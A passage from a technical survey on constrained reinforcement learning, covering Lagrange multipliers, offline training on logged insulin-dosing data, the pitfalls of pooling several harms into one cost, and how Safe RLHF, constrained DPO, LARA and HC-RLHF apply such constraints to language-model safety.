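where β now stands for the fixed penalty. This differs from fixing λ in the ordinary Lagrangian, which also rewards a policy for staying below the budget. In the two-policy example, a mixture that uses A with probability p has a return of 4 + 6p and a cost of 20p. Up to p = 1/4, using A more often only adds reward. Beyond that point, the objective changes at a rate of 6 − 20β, which is negative for any β above 0.3. Every such β therefore gives the correct mixture, so one needs only a lower bound on the penalty instead of its exact value.

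The guarantee holds only if the penalty exceeds λ*, which is impossible when no finite λ* exists, as can happen with a budget of zero. Training must also find the best policy for the penalised objective, and a very large β makes that harder because cost dominates the gradient as soon as the policy crosses the limit. The formula also needs the policy's expected cost. If the estimate for A is half its true cost, the penalty starts at p = 1/2, where the true cost is 10. Increasing β doesn't correct this error.

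### What carries over to a fixed log

Most of this evidence comes from online experiments that measured cost by running the policy, but some of the lessons should carry over to offline training. Units affect the multiplier in the same way, λ still falls slowly under a tight budget, and a policy that lags behind λ can still cause oscillation. A steadier multiplier also helps offline, because the quality of the final policy then depends less on when training stops.

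Other benefits matter less offline. Stooke and colleagues designed PID control largely to reduce violations during training, which do no harm if the policy is never run. The advantage that Spoor and colleagues found for automatic updates over a fixed λ may also shrink, because changing λ does not change the logged data. Online, a robot that begins recklessly collects different data from a cautious one and may discover better ways to earn reward.

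The main difference is that an offline λ step uses only a predicted cost. In the damped-cycle example, suppose the critic predicts half the true cost. Proportional and integral control will smoothly bring the prediction to 5, when the true cost is 10. The ordinary update would oscillate around the same wrong value. The policy may therefore exceed the budget even when the training curve is smooth.

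The derivative term has an extra problem offline, because predicted cost can rise while the policy stays the same. A new cost critic often starts with predictions near zero, which increase as Bellman updates pass later costs back to earlier states. The controller responds to this increase as it would to a policy that is becoming more dangerous. While the early predictions are too low, λ stays at zero and the policy trains without a cost penalty.

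PID control doesn't solve these problems by itself, since BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag used it in the DSRL benchmark and still often exceeded their budgets. The approach of Wu, Tang and colleagues looks more relevant because it deals with the cost estimate directly. But it relies on new data to reduce the critics' disagreement. An offline learner gets no new data, so it would have to remain cautious wherever the log contains few examples.

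### Choosing settings without trial runs

In online reinforcement learning, a user can try several settings, run the resulting policies and keep the best one. Spoor and colleagues suggest doing the same within a single training run, by deploying the policy that performed best during it. A hospital with only logged data has to choose using estimates of how each policy would perform.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for ordinary offline learning. They found that offline algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters, but that with a careful choice of algorithm and value estimator, they could reliably rank the trained policies using only logged data and pick one close to the best.

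That is encouraging for reward, but even a perfect ranking by cost doesn't show which policies are within budget.

Trying many settings also increases the risk of approving an unsafe policy by chance. Suppose a hospital trains twenty policies with different settings, each with a true cost of 8 against a budget of 5. If the cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, each policy has about a 7% chance of appearing safe, and the chance that at least one does is about 75%. If the hospital keeps part of the log aside and re-evaluates the chosen policy on it, the chance of a second mistake is again about 7%. This only helps with random error, because if the log lacks examples of a dangerous dose, the part kept aside lacks them too.

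A user can detect some faults without a simulator. One test is to train at two very different budgets and compare the doses that the two policies choose in logged states. If the doses are the same even though the log's average cost is well above the tighter budget, the multiplier probably isn't working. Another is to multiply all rewards by 10, adjust the settings to match and check that the policy stays roughly the same. Failing either test is a good reason to reject the setup, though passing both doesn't show that a policy meets its budget.

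Changing the budget usually requires retraining. The right λ generally changes with κ, but a Lagrangian method trains the policy for one budget, and changing λ after training doesn't affect the policy's actions. The step size η may need to change too, because ηκ limits how fast λ can fall. Methods such as CDT, CCAC and CAPS avoid retraining by taking the budget into account when the policy runs.

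Continuing to train the same policy online does not easily fix the problem either. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the multipliers from offline and online learning may not match. In the two-policy example, a critic that estimates A's cost at half its true value leads to an offline multiplier of 0.6. Online, where the learner measures the true cost, the correct multiplier is 0.3. The learner therefore starts too cautiously and needs at least six updates with η = 0.01 to bring the multiplier down. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 5, it would need at least 300.

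## What one cost number hides

So far, every budget has applied to a single cost. The algorithms can handle several kinds of harm by giving each one its own cost, budget and multiplier, so papers often treat the single-cost case as no loss of generality. In practice, though, people often add the harms together and set one budget for the total, and this changes which policies the constraint allows.

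Suppose the hospital also counts hours of dangerously high glucose. It wants low and high glucose to average at most 5 hours each per stay. To use a method with one multiplier, it adds the two counts and sets a budget of 10. Training then compares three policies:

| Policy | Low-glucose hours | High-glucose hours | Pooled cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
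| Lopsided | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 70 |

The lopsided policy gives more insulin than the balanced one, replacing most of the high-glucose hours with low-glucose hours. Low glucose can kill quickly, and under the lopsided policy it lasts 1.9 times as long as the hospital allows. But both policies have a pooled cost of 10, so both are feasible, and the lopsided one has the higher return.

The multiplier can't prevent this. Neither policy exceeds the pooled budget, so λ does not change. Raising λ by hand would not help, because the Lagrangian scores are 60 and 70 at every λ. Even with a perfect cost critic, training would choose the lopsided policy. With separate multipliers λ₁ for low glucose and λ₂ for high glucose, the lopsided policy would score 70 − 4.5λ₁ + 4.5λ₂, which is below 60 once λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by more than about 2.2.

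### Adding harms sets an exchange rate

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected totals of the two harms, and suppose the hospital adds them with weights w₁ and w₂. The Lagrangian is then

$$J_R-\lambda\,(w_1J_1+w_2J_2-\kappa)$$

The penalty is λw₁ for an hour of low glucose and λw₂ for an hour of high glucose, so the ratio between them is w₁/w₂ whatever λ is. The multiplier therefore controls how much reward the hospital gives up to reduce total harm, but not how the two harms are weighted against each other. If the harms are simply added, an hour of low glucose always counts the same as an hour of high glucose.

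With separate limits, nobody has to choose this rate in advance, and a policy can't make up for a sixth hour of low glucose by avoiding an hour of high glucose.

The rate can also depend on choices that seem clerical, such as units. If the ward's software records low glucose in hours and high glucose in minutes, adding the two columns makes an hour of low glucose count as much as a minute of high glucose. If the log stores only the sum, nobody can recover the two counts later to change the rate.

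### Weights that protect every limit

Some weights do guarantee every separate limit. If harm i has the limit dᵢ, divide each harm by its limit and set the pooled budget to 1:

$$\frac{J_1}{d_1}+\frac{J_2}{d_2}+\dots+\frac{J_n}{d_n}\ \le\ 1$$

No term is negative, so no term can exceed 1, and every harm stays within its limit. The weights 1/dᵢ are also the smallest that guarantee this. If the weight on some harm were smaller, a policy that caused only that harm could exceed that harm's limit and still meet the pooled budget.

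The guarantee excludes many acceptable policies. With two harms, the separate limits allow a rectangle of cost pairs, but the pooled budget allows only the triangle below the rectangle's diagonal, which is half the area. With n harms, the pooled budget allows 1/n! of the volume, which is 1/6 for three harms and 1/24 for four.

The n! is the number of ways to order n coordinates. Rescaling each harm by its limit turns the permitted region into a cube with sides of length 1, and the pooled budget keeps the points whose coordinates add up to at most 1. Replacing the coordinates of each such point with their running totals (x₁, then x₁ + x₂, and so on) leaves volumes unchanged and gives exactly the points of the cube whose coordinates are in ascending order. Each of the n! orders takes up an equal share of the cube, so the pooled budget keeps 1/n! of it.

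These fractions describe cost vectors, and the fraction of return lost may be much smaller. On the ward, the balanced and lopsided policies both have a rescaled total of 2, so neither meets the budget of 1. The best option within that budget is to follow the lopsided policy in half the stays and the cautious one in the rest. This averages 4.75 hours of low glucose and 0.25 hours of high glucose, with a return of 55. Under separate limits, the balanced policy is the best choice even when mixing is possible, and it returns 60.

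Raising the pooled budget from 1 to n would again allow every policy that meets the separate limits, but it would also let a single harm reach n times its limit. This is the same constraint as the hospital's original budget of 10, expressed in different units.

### The right weights come too late

Another choice of weights reproduces the separate limits without losing any return. It uses the solution to the problem with separate limits, which gives the best policy π* and the optimal multipliers λᵢ*. If the weights are these multipliers and the pooled budget is the sum of λᵢ*dᵢ, then π* is also optimal for the pooled problem.

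The proof needs strong duality for several budgets at once. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove it for any number of constraints, provided that some policy is strictly within all of them. For any policy π that meets the pooled budget,

$$J_R(\pi)\ \le\ J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i^{*}\bigl(J_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)\ \le\ J_R(\pi^{*})$$

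The first inequality holds because the pooled budget keeps the sum at or below zero. The second holds because π* maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, and its sum is zero by complementary slackness. Since π* also meets the pooled budget, it is optimal for the pooled problem.

Finding these weights requires solving the separate problem first, and they change whenever the hospital changes a limit.

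Ties are a second drawback. Suppose the ward's only choices are these:

| Policy | Low-glucose hours | High-glucose hours | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 0 | 90 |
| Y | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 30 |

When both limits are 5, the best solution uses each policy for a third of the stays and returns 60. The optimal multipliers are 4 for low glucose and 2 for high glucose, so the pooled budget is 4 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 30. Policy Y alone has a pooled cost of 30 and also returns 60. It is therefore optimal for the pooled problem, even though its high-glucose hours are three times the limit.

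Such ties are common in problems with finitely many states and actions. A best policy that uses up n budgets is typically a mixture of n + 1 policies, all with the same score at the optimal multipliers. The pooled budget fixes only one combination of the policies' shares in the mixture. With two budgets, any change in the shares that keeps the pooled cost the same lowers one harm and raises the other, so every pooled solution except the intended one breaks a limit. A penalty for departing from a reference policy can remove the ties, because it leaves only one best policy for each setting of the multipliers.

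Adding the harms into one cost doesn't change which policies are feasible if every limit is zero. With any positive weights, a weighted sum of non-negative harms is zero only when each harm is zero. But Lagrangian methods handle this case worst, because there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the budget.

### Fourteen categories in one cost model

Language models are a prominent example of pooled harms. Developers often fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn a high predicted reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate cost model for harm and a multiplier to weigh harm against helpfulness.

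They define the general problem with m costs and m limits, then train a single cost model. The annotators check each answer against fourteen categories:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime and theft
- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit content
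- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotators also say which answer in each pair is more harmful. For a pair in which y⁺ is the more harmful answer and y⁻ the less harmful one, the cost model C minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y^{+})-C(y^{-})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s^{+}C(y^{+})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s^{-}C(y^{-})\bigr)$$

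Here σ is the logistic function, and each s is +1 if annotators labeled that answer harmful and −1 if they labeled it safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so costs can be negative, unlike the hours on the ward.

This loss does little to determine how costs compare across categories of harm. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so annotators seldom compare an answer that leaks private data with one that explains how to get a weapon. The loss pushes the costs of both answers above zero, but little of the data indicates which should be higher or by how much, so that depends on how the network generalises. This is inferred from the loss function, and Dai and colleagues did not test it.

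Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Combining the categories would then hide nothing, as with the zero limits on the ward, because an answer with no harm overall has none in any category. They found this goal difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Under that limit, fewer insults can offset more instructions for fraud.

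Protecting fourteen separate limits with one weighted sum would be very restrictive. A policy that caused all the harms in equal proportion to their limits could reach only a fourteenth of each limit. By volume, the weighted sum would allow only about one part in 87 billion of the harm combinations that the separate limits allow.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. The paper doesn't break this total down by category. If the prompts were divided evenly among the 14 categories, each would have about 7.1% of them. The total could then be 2.45% even if the model gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts in one category and to none in the others, though nothing suggests that this happened.

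The cost model's accuracy has the same limitation. In the last round, the model correctly classified 85.88% of test answers as safe or harmful, but its accuracy could have been similar across all categories or poor in a few.

Dai and colleagues themselves make a good case against pooling. They separated helpfulness from harmlessness partly because annotators agreed less often when asked for one overall preference (61.65%) than when asked about helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%). The same argument might apply to the fourteen harms, although they did not separate these in their experiment.

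### Which parts are offline

Safe RLHF is only partly offline. Within each round, the reward and cost models train on a fixed set of labelled answers. The language model then trains with PPO, generating new answers at every step, and the λ update uses a running average of their predicted costs. Nobody reads these answers during training, so a bad one does no harm.

The λ update therefore uses scores for the current policy's own answers, which an offline learner on the ward can't get. But those scores come from the cost model, which may be inaccurate for answers unlike the labelled ones. New labels in the second and third rounds, including labels for prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, partly protect against such errors.

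Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, move more of the work offline. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on stored pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Their constrained version repeats these steps:

1. Score both answers in every stored pair by r − λc, where r is the predicted reward and c the predicted cost.
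2. Mark the answer with the higher score as preferred, and train the language model on the relabelled pairs with DPO.
3. Generate four new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, average their predicted costs and update λ.

The first two steps resemble O3SRL, which relabels logged transitions with a new reward for each λ. Only the third step needs new answers.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, don't retrain the language model at all. Their method, LARA, samples several answers and picks the one with the highest r − λc. To choose λ, it takes K sampled answers to each of a small set of prompts and reweights them. For one prompt, the estimated cost at a given λ is

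$$\frac{\sum_k c_k\,e^{(r_k-\lambda c_k)/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{(r_k-\lambda c_k)/\beta}}$$

where β controls how far the chosen answers may depart from the model's usual ones. The estimate never rises as λ grows, so a binary search finds the λ at which the average over prompts equals the budget.

This is off-policy evaluation by reweighting, but LARA treats an entire answer as one decision, so it avoids the long product of ratios that is the worst problem in reweighting whole hospital stays. The estimate is still less reliable if few of the sampled answers are safe, because those few then get most of the weight. The link to the constrained problem is exact only for methods that choose between complete answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues call the calibrated λ a heuristic for methods that steer the model word by word.

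| Method | Uses stored data | Needs new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | To train the reward and cost models in each round | For every update to the policy and to λ |
| Constrained DPO | To train the policy on relabelled pairs | To estimate cost for each update to λ |
| LARA | To choose λ from scored answers of the frozen model | To serve each user |

All three enforce a limit on one average cost. The constrained DPO results show that a model can meet such a limit while many of its individual answers are harmful. With a limit of zero, λ settled near 0.4, and the model trained with that value had a mean cost of −0.58 on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of answers would have a cost above zero, which counts as harmful. A model trained with λ = 1 had a mean of −9.47 and a standard deviation of 12.41, which would put about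 22% of answers above zero.

Liu, Zheng and Sun still call the first model optimal because its mean reward was higher, 4.26 against 2.90, and its mean cost was within the limit. They acknowledge that it gave more harmful answers than the other. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it explained how, while the model with λ = 1 mostly discussed permits and customs clearance.

### Safety compensation

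The lopsided policy on the ward exploited a sum over kinds of harm. The smuggling answer instead involves an average over prompts, which lets very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. The ward's averaged budget likewise lets very safe outcomes for some patients offset harm to others.

Fixing one kind of pooling doesn't fix the other. With separate limits of 5 hours, a policy could still leave nine patients with no low-glucose hours and the tenth with 50. If the hospital instead capped each patient's total at 10 hours, a policy could still leave every patient with 9.5 hours of low glucose.

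Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call pooling costs across prompts "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

Negative costs make the problem much worse than it is on the ward. A budget on the average cost limits how many patients can suffer a given amount of harm only when costs can't fall below zero. If 99% of answers have a cost of 0.1 and the other 1% have a cost of −10, the average is just below zero, although almost every answer is unsafe.

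Peng and colleagues show the effect in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied without reducing the unsafe answers.

To fix this, they replace each answer's cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers in the example then have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. The average is zero only if essentially every answer is safe. In each batch, the algorithm updates the policy on safe answers using reward alone and applies λ only to unsafe ones. Trained this way, the same starting model gave fewer unsafe answers.

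The stricter constraint brings back the zero-budget problem, because the average of max(C, 0) is never negative and a λ updated from it can't fall. The method would also be harder to use on the ward, where a patient's cost builds up over the stay. The state would have to include the number of dangerous hours so far, so that only hours beyond the patient's own limit count toward the cost. The rectified cost stops one prompt from compensating for another, but it still combines all fourteen categories into a single number.

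### Confidence limits and tail limits

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, the uncertainty in the measured average. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains one model under a deliberately pessimistic cost constraint, then tests it on m prompts held back from training. It releases the model only if

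$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\ \le\ 0$$

where c̄ is the mean cost on those prompts, s is the standard deviation and t depends on the chosen confidence level. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. At 90% confidence, the method should release a model with an average cost above zero at most one time in ten, as long as users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

In thirty trials at that level, it never released such a model. That is just enough trials to support the claim, since zero failures in thirty put the true failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. In single trials with the cost limit tightened in steps from 0 to −12, the HC-RLHF model met all five limits, while the Safe RLHF model missed the two strictest.

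The guarantee covers the average cost, not individual answers. Suppose a model has the same mean and spread as the constrained DPO model, −0.58 and 16.70, and is tested on 4,000 prompts, the number Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues used in one experiment. Its upper bound at 90% confidence is −0.24, so it passes, although nearly half of its answers may be harmful. More test prompts would only make passing easier. A wider spread makes passing harder, but with 4,000 prompts even a spread of 16.70 adds only 0.34 to the bound.

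The test's threshold of zero is also a problem. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the two terms that Safe RLHF uses to tie zero to the safety labels. Adding 10 to the cost of both answers in every pair would leave the training loss unchanged, so a mean cost below zero does not by itself show that most answers are safe, however confident one is about the mean.

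A limit on the worst cases comes closer to protecting individuals. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction β of cases. In the earlier example, nineteen patients had no dangerous hours and a twentieth had forty, so the average over the worst 10% of patients is 20 hours. A hospital that limited this average to 5 hours would reject the policy.

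Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues apply CVaR to individual steps instead of whole episodes. Their framework adds one variable per constraint. When these variables are fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one with modified rewards. Strong duality then carries over under an additional assumption. They point out that methods that apply CVaR to episode totals have no comparable result linking the Lagrangian to the original problem.

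If 2% of hours on the ward are dangerous and each has a cost of 1, the worst 10% of hours have an average cost of 0.2, whether the dangerous hours fall on one patient or on many. A step-by-step tail limit would then just be a rescaled limit on the average. Basing the cost on how far glucose had fallen would help, because a few extreme hours would then stand out from many mild ones.

The Lagrangian framework doesn't require combining harms into one cost, since each constraint has its own multiplier. But a tail limit on a combined cost would still treat low and high glucose as interchangeable. The tail limit was also designed for online learning. In a fixed dataset, data is scarcest in the tail, so the estimate would depend on the few worst recorded cases.

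### Did any category get worse?

Arithmetically, a pooled score can improve while one kind of harm increases, but the published totals don't show whether this happens in trained language models.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in eight categories: crime, immoral behaviour, insults, emotional harm, privacy, social bias, pornography and physical harm. GPT-4 judged the answers, and HC-RLHF did at least as well in every category. This is some evidence that its overall advantage did not come at the expense of any one category.

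The comparison is small, though. The reported percentages correspond to 83 prompts, or about ten per category on average. HC-RLHF won 23, tied 46 and lost 14. Comparing two fine-tuned models also doesn't show whether either became more harmful in some category than the model it started from.

A direct test would measure the share of harmful answers in each category before and after training. It would need far more prompts than this comparison had. With ten prompts in a category, an increase from 10% to 30% is only two more harmful answers, which could easily be chance.

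## Separate budgets for separate harms

With a separate limit dᵢ for each of n harms, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_i(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n$$

Each harm then has its own multiplier, which responds only to that harm:

$$L=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\bigl(J_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(J_i(\pi)-d_i)\bigr)$$

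An actor-critic learner also needs one cost critic Qᵢ for each harm, and its policy update lowers −Q_R + ΣλᵢQᵢ. Le, Voloshin and Yue already used roughly this method, with two limits, in their racetrack experiment on a fixed log.

On the ward, separate limits of 5 hours rule out the lopsided policy that the pooled budget of 10 allowed. Suppose both multipliers start at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The lopsided policy is 4.5 hours over the low-glucose limit and 4.5 hours under the other, so λ₁ rises by 0.45 per round and λ₂ falls until it reaches zero:

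| Round | λ₁ (low glucose) | λ₂ (high glucose) | Score of lopsided | Score of balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70.0 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 66.0 | 60 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 61.9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0 | 59.4 | 60 |

In the fourth round, training switches to the balanced policy. It meets both limits exactly, so neither multiplier moves again.

Separate limits also reduce the harm an inaccurate critic can cause. Suppose the critic for low glucose predicts half the true hours. Under the pooled budget, a policy could lead to 20 hours of low glucose while the critic predicted 10. Under separate limits, it could lead to at most 10 hours. That is still twice the limit, but low glucose can't also use up the allowance for high glucose.

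### Limits that pull against each other

More insulin means fewer high-glucose hours and more low-glucose ones, so the two multipliers push the dose in opposite directions. This is harmless if some dose satisfies both limits. But suppose the ward's sickest patients spend 12 hours out of range whatever the dose, and the dose only determines how those hours are split between low and high. A policy can then meet either 5-hour limit but not both.

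The two excesses then always add up to 2 hours, so λ₁ + λ₂ rises by at least 2η at every update. With η = 0.01, the sum is at least 2,000 after 100,000 updates. If the two multipliers are equal, the total penalty is the same at every dose, so they don't affect the choice of dose, however large they are. But large multipliers magnify errors in the critics' predictions. With both at 1,000, an error of 0.01 hours in one critic's prediction counts as much as 10 units of reward.

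The same thing happens with any set of limits that mixture policies can't meet. There are then non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of the excesses positive for every policy, and the sum of the multipliers with those same weights grows without bound. If some policy is strictly below every limit, Slater's condition bounds the sum of the multipliers, just as it bounds a single multiplier. On the original ward, the cautious policy is 5 hours below both limits and gives up 20 units of return, so the optimal multipliers add up to at most 4. Adding limits tends to leave less room below them, which allows larger multipliers.

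Limits can also overlap. If the ward records low-glucose hours twice under different names, the two multipliers rise together, and the total penalty on those hours grows twice as fast. The duplication unintentionally doubles the effective step size, though the exact solution stays the same.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify redundant and conflicting limits by comparing the gradients of their costs. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise that cost most. Two limits are *redundant* if these directions nearly coincide and *conflicting* if they are nearly opposite. Their example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. At a given moment, the first two requirements may be redundant while the minimum speed conflicts with staying in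 lane. The classification depends on the current policy, so it can change during training.

### Two remedies from online learning

Yao and colleagues' remedy, GradS, changes the policy update. It goes through the costs in random order, keeping the first cost's gradient and then each later gradient that neither duplicates nor opposes one already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the fraction of gradients kept.

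When two harms conflict, GradS keeps one gradient at random and halves it, so each harm has on average a quarter of the influence it would have in a plain sum, compared with half when the harms are independent. The multipliers can rise to compensate, and the random choice helps the policy escape places where opposing gradients cancel. The convergence bound has a term that grows with the number of discarded gradients and doesn't vanish with more training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will converge if the limits conflict throughout training.

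The experiments used simulated robots and four online learning algorithms. Each cost below is the highest ratio of a cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means a limit was exceeded. On a drone task with limits on position and top speed, which are probably redundant, plain multipliers earned an average reward of 230 at a cost of 0.84, and GradS earned 367 at 0.92. On the corresponding ball task, the two methods differed little and both slightly exceeded the limit. Adding a minimum speed made a car task much harder. Plain multipliers earned 22 at a cost of 2.94, while GradS earned 197 at 0.72.

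Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to control video-game characters by stating how often each behaviour may occur. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 weight combinations gave a policy that met both and did well at the task, but with all three, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

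Learned multipliers avoid that search, but an impossible limit breaks them. Roy and colleagues required a character never to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps, then replaced this with a feasible limit. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Their remedy makes the weights on reward and on all the harms add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

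Training adjusts z_k instead of λ_k, and λ₀ is the weight on reward. This kept training stable in the same test. But it limits only the size of the updates, so the weight on harm k relative to reward, λ_k/λ₀ = e^{z_k − a₀}, can still grow without bound. As printed, z_k also can't fall below zero, so harm k keeps a positive weight even when it is far below its limit.

A character that could meet each of five limits separately learned to meet all five together by giving up on the task. Roy and colleagues therefore added a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and weighted the reward by that requirement's multiplier instead of λ₀ whenever the multiplier was larger. The character then met the limits and reached the goal. This works only if the character can reach the goal that often within the limits. Otherwise, the sixth requirement creates another set of requirements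 that can't all be met.

Neither team tested its remedy offline, and Yao and colleagues list offline testing as future work. Normalising the weights should also help with a fixed log, because it doesn't depend on new data. The case for GradS is weaker, since part of its benefit comes from better exploration, and an offline learner doesn't explore.

### Putting harms in order

Another approach ranks the harms to decide what to sacrifice when the limits can't all hold. Yang and colleagues do this offline with LexiSafe-MC, the version of LexiSafe for several costs. The learner first minimises the most important cost, then minimises the next cost among policies within the first cost's limit, and so on. Finally, it maximises reward among policies within every limit.

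If some policy meets all the limits, their order does not affect the final answer, because the last stage searches the same set of policies either way. The order does matter for the patients with 12 hours out of range. Ranking low glucose first gives 5 low hours and 7 high ones, while ranking high glucose first gives 7 low and 5 high. In their case, the strict definition leaves no policy for the reward stage to choose from, so a practical algorithm has to relax it.

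Each training step of LexiSafe-MC goes as follows:

1. Update the reward critics and a separate pair of critics for each cost.
2. For each cost, average the predicted future cost over the batch and smooth the result.
3. Going through the costs in order of priority, compare each smoothed estimate with its limit to update λⱼ, then move the policy towards logged actions that are better than usual on that cost.
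4. Update the policy for reward as in the single-cost version, but with a separate penalty for each cost, weighted by λⱼ.

As printed, these steps don't enforce the ranking. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a crash step followed by a speed step gives almost the same policy as the reverse. The speed step also has no term to keep it from undoing the crash step's progress. Only the reward step includes the multipliers, and it treats all the costs alike. Yang and colleagues describe results in which the speed phase begins once the crash limit is met, so the program they ran probably completes one phase before starting the next. The multipliers have the same fault as the one in the single-cost version, because their inputs also come from critics trained only on logged actions.

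The amount of data that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\ \max\bigl(K\,c_m^2\,C_{\text{safe}},\ r_m^2\,C_{\text{perf}}\bigr)\times\text{(network size)}$$

where K is the number of phases, c_m and r_m are the largest cost and reward per step, and the two C's measure how well the log covers the policies in the safety and reward phases. When the cost term is the larger one, doubling the number of phases doubles the data. At their discount factor of 0.995, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 1.6 billion, so the formula is no use for sizing a real dataset.

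The linear growth in K is probably too pessimistic. The proof adds up the data that each phase needs, but all the phases train on the same log. If every transition records all the costs, the same transitions can train every critic. Requiring all the error bounds to hold at once then adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of K.

The only experiment with several costs used one simulated driving task, MetaDrive's "easydense", for which the DSRL data records crashes and speeding separately. Yang and colleagues tried the two costs in both orders. Each time, the first cost fell, then the second, and then reward rose while both costs stayed within their limits. They report these results as training curves, without a table of final rewards and costs.

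The baseline was an ordinary offline learner trained on reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs. The weight on speeding was 1 and the weight on crashes was 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. No setting gave a satisfactory policy. But every setting weighted crashes at least ten times as heavily as speeding, and the weights stayed fixed. The comparison also lacks a method with two learned multipliers and no ranking, so we can't tell from it whether the ranking helps.

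### Several limits without multipliers

Some offline methods enforce several limits without learning a Lagrange multiplier for any of them. In *POCE* (2024), Guan, Shen and colleagues limit both the total cost of an episode and the cost of its worst step. They found that a robot with an acceptable total could still have a per-step cost above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in about a tenth of cases.

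POCE turns the worst-step limit into a limit on a total. It tracks the highest cost so far and, when a step exceeds it, assigns a second cost equal to the excess. If the costs of four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the second costs are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum, 0.7. The learner can treat the second cost like any other, provided the state includes the highest cost so far. But the limit applies to the average over episodes, so some episodes can still contain a much worse step.

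At each update, POCE checks its predictions for both costs. If both are within their limits, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce a cost that exceeds its limit. If no policy can meet both limits, nothing grows without bound, but the policy stops learning from reward. A single overestimate is enough to cause the same problem, because POCE compares each limit with the highest prediction in the batch.

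Guan and colleagues collected their own logs, because no standard dataset suited the problem. They compared POCE with three offline learners that had a multiplier for each limit. In one comparison, with six logs from two robot tasks and a total-cost limit of 5, the results averaged:

| Method | Reward | Total cost | Worst-step violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 11.78 | 5.74 | 0.19% |
| CCRR | 11.92 | 5.61 | 0.21% |
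| CPQ-Lag | 12.64 | 7.44 | 0.28% |
| POCE | 13.06 | 4.51 | 0.09% |

POCE kept its average total cost within the limit on all six logs, while BCQ-Lag did so on one, CCRR on two and CPQ-Lag on none. This is useful offline evidence about handling two limits, though both concern the same kind of harm.

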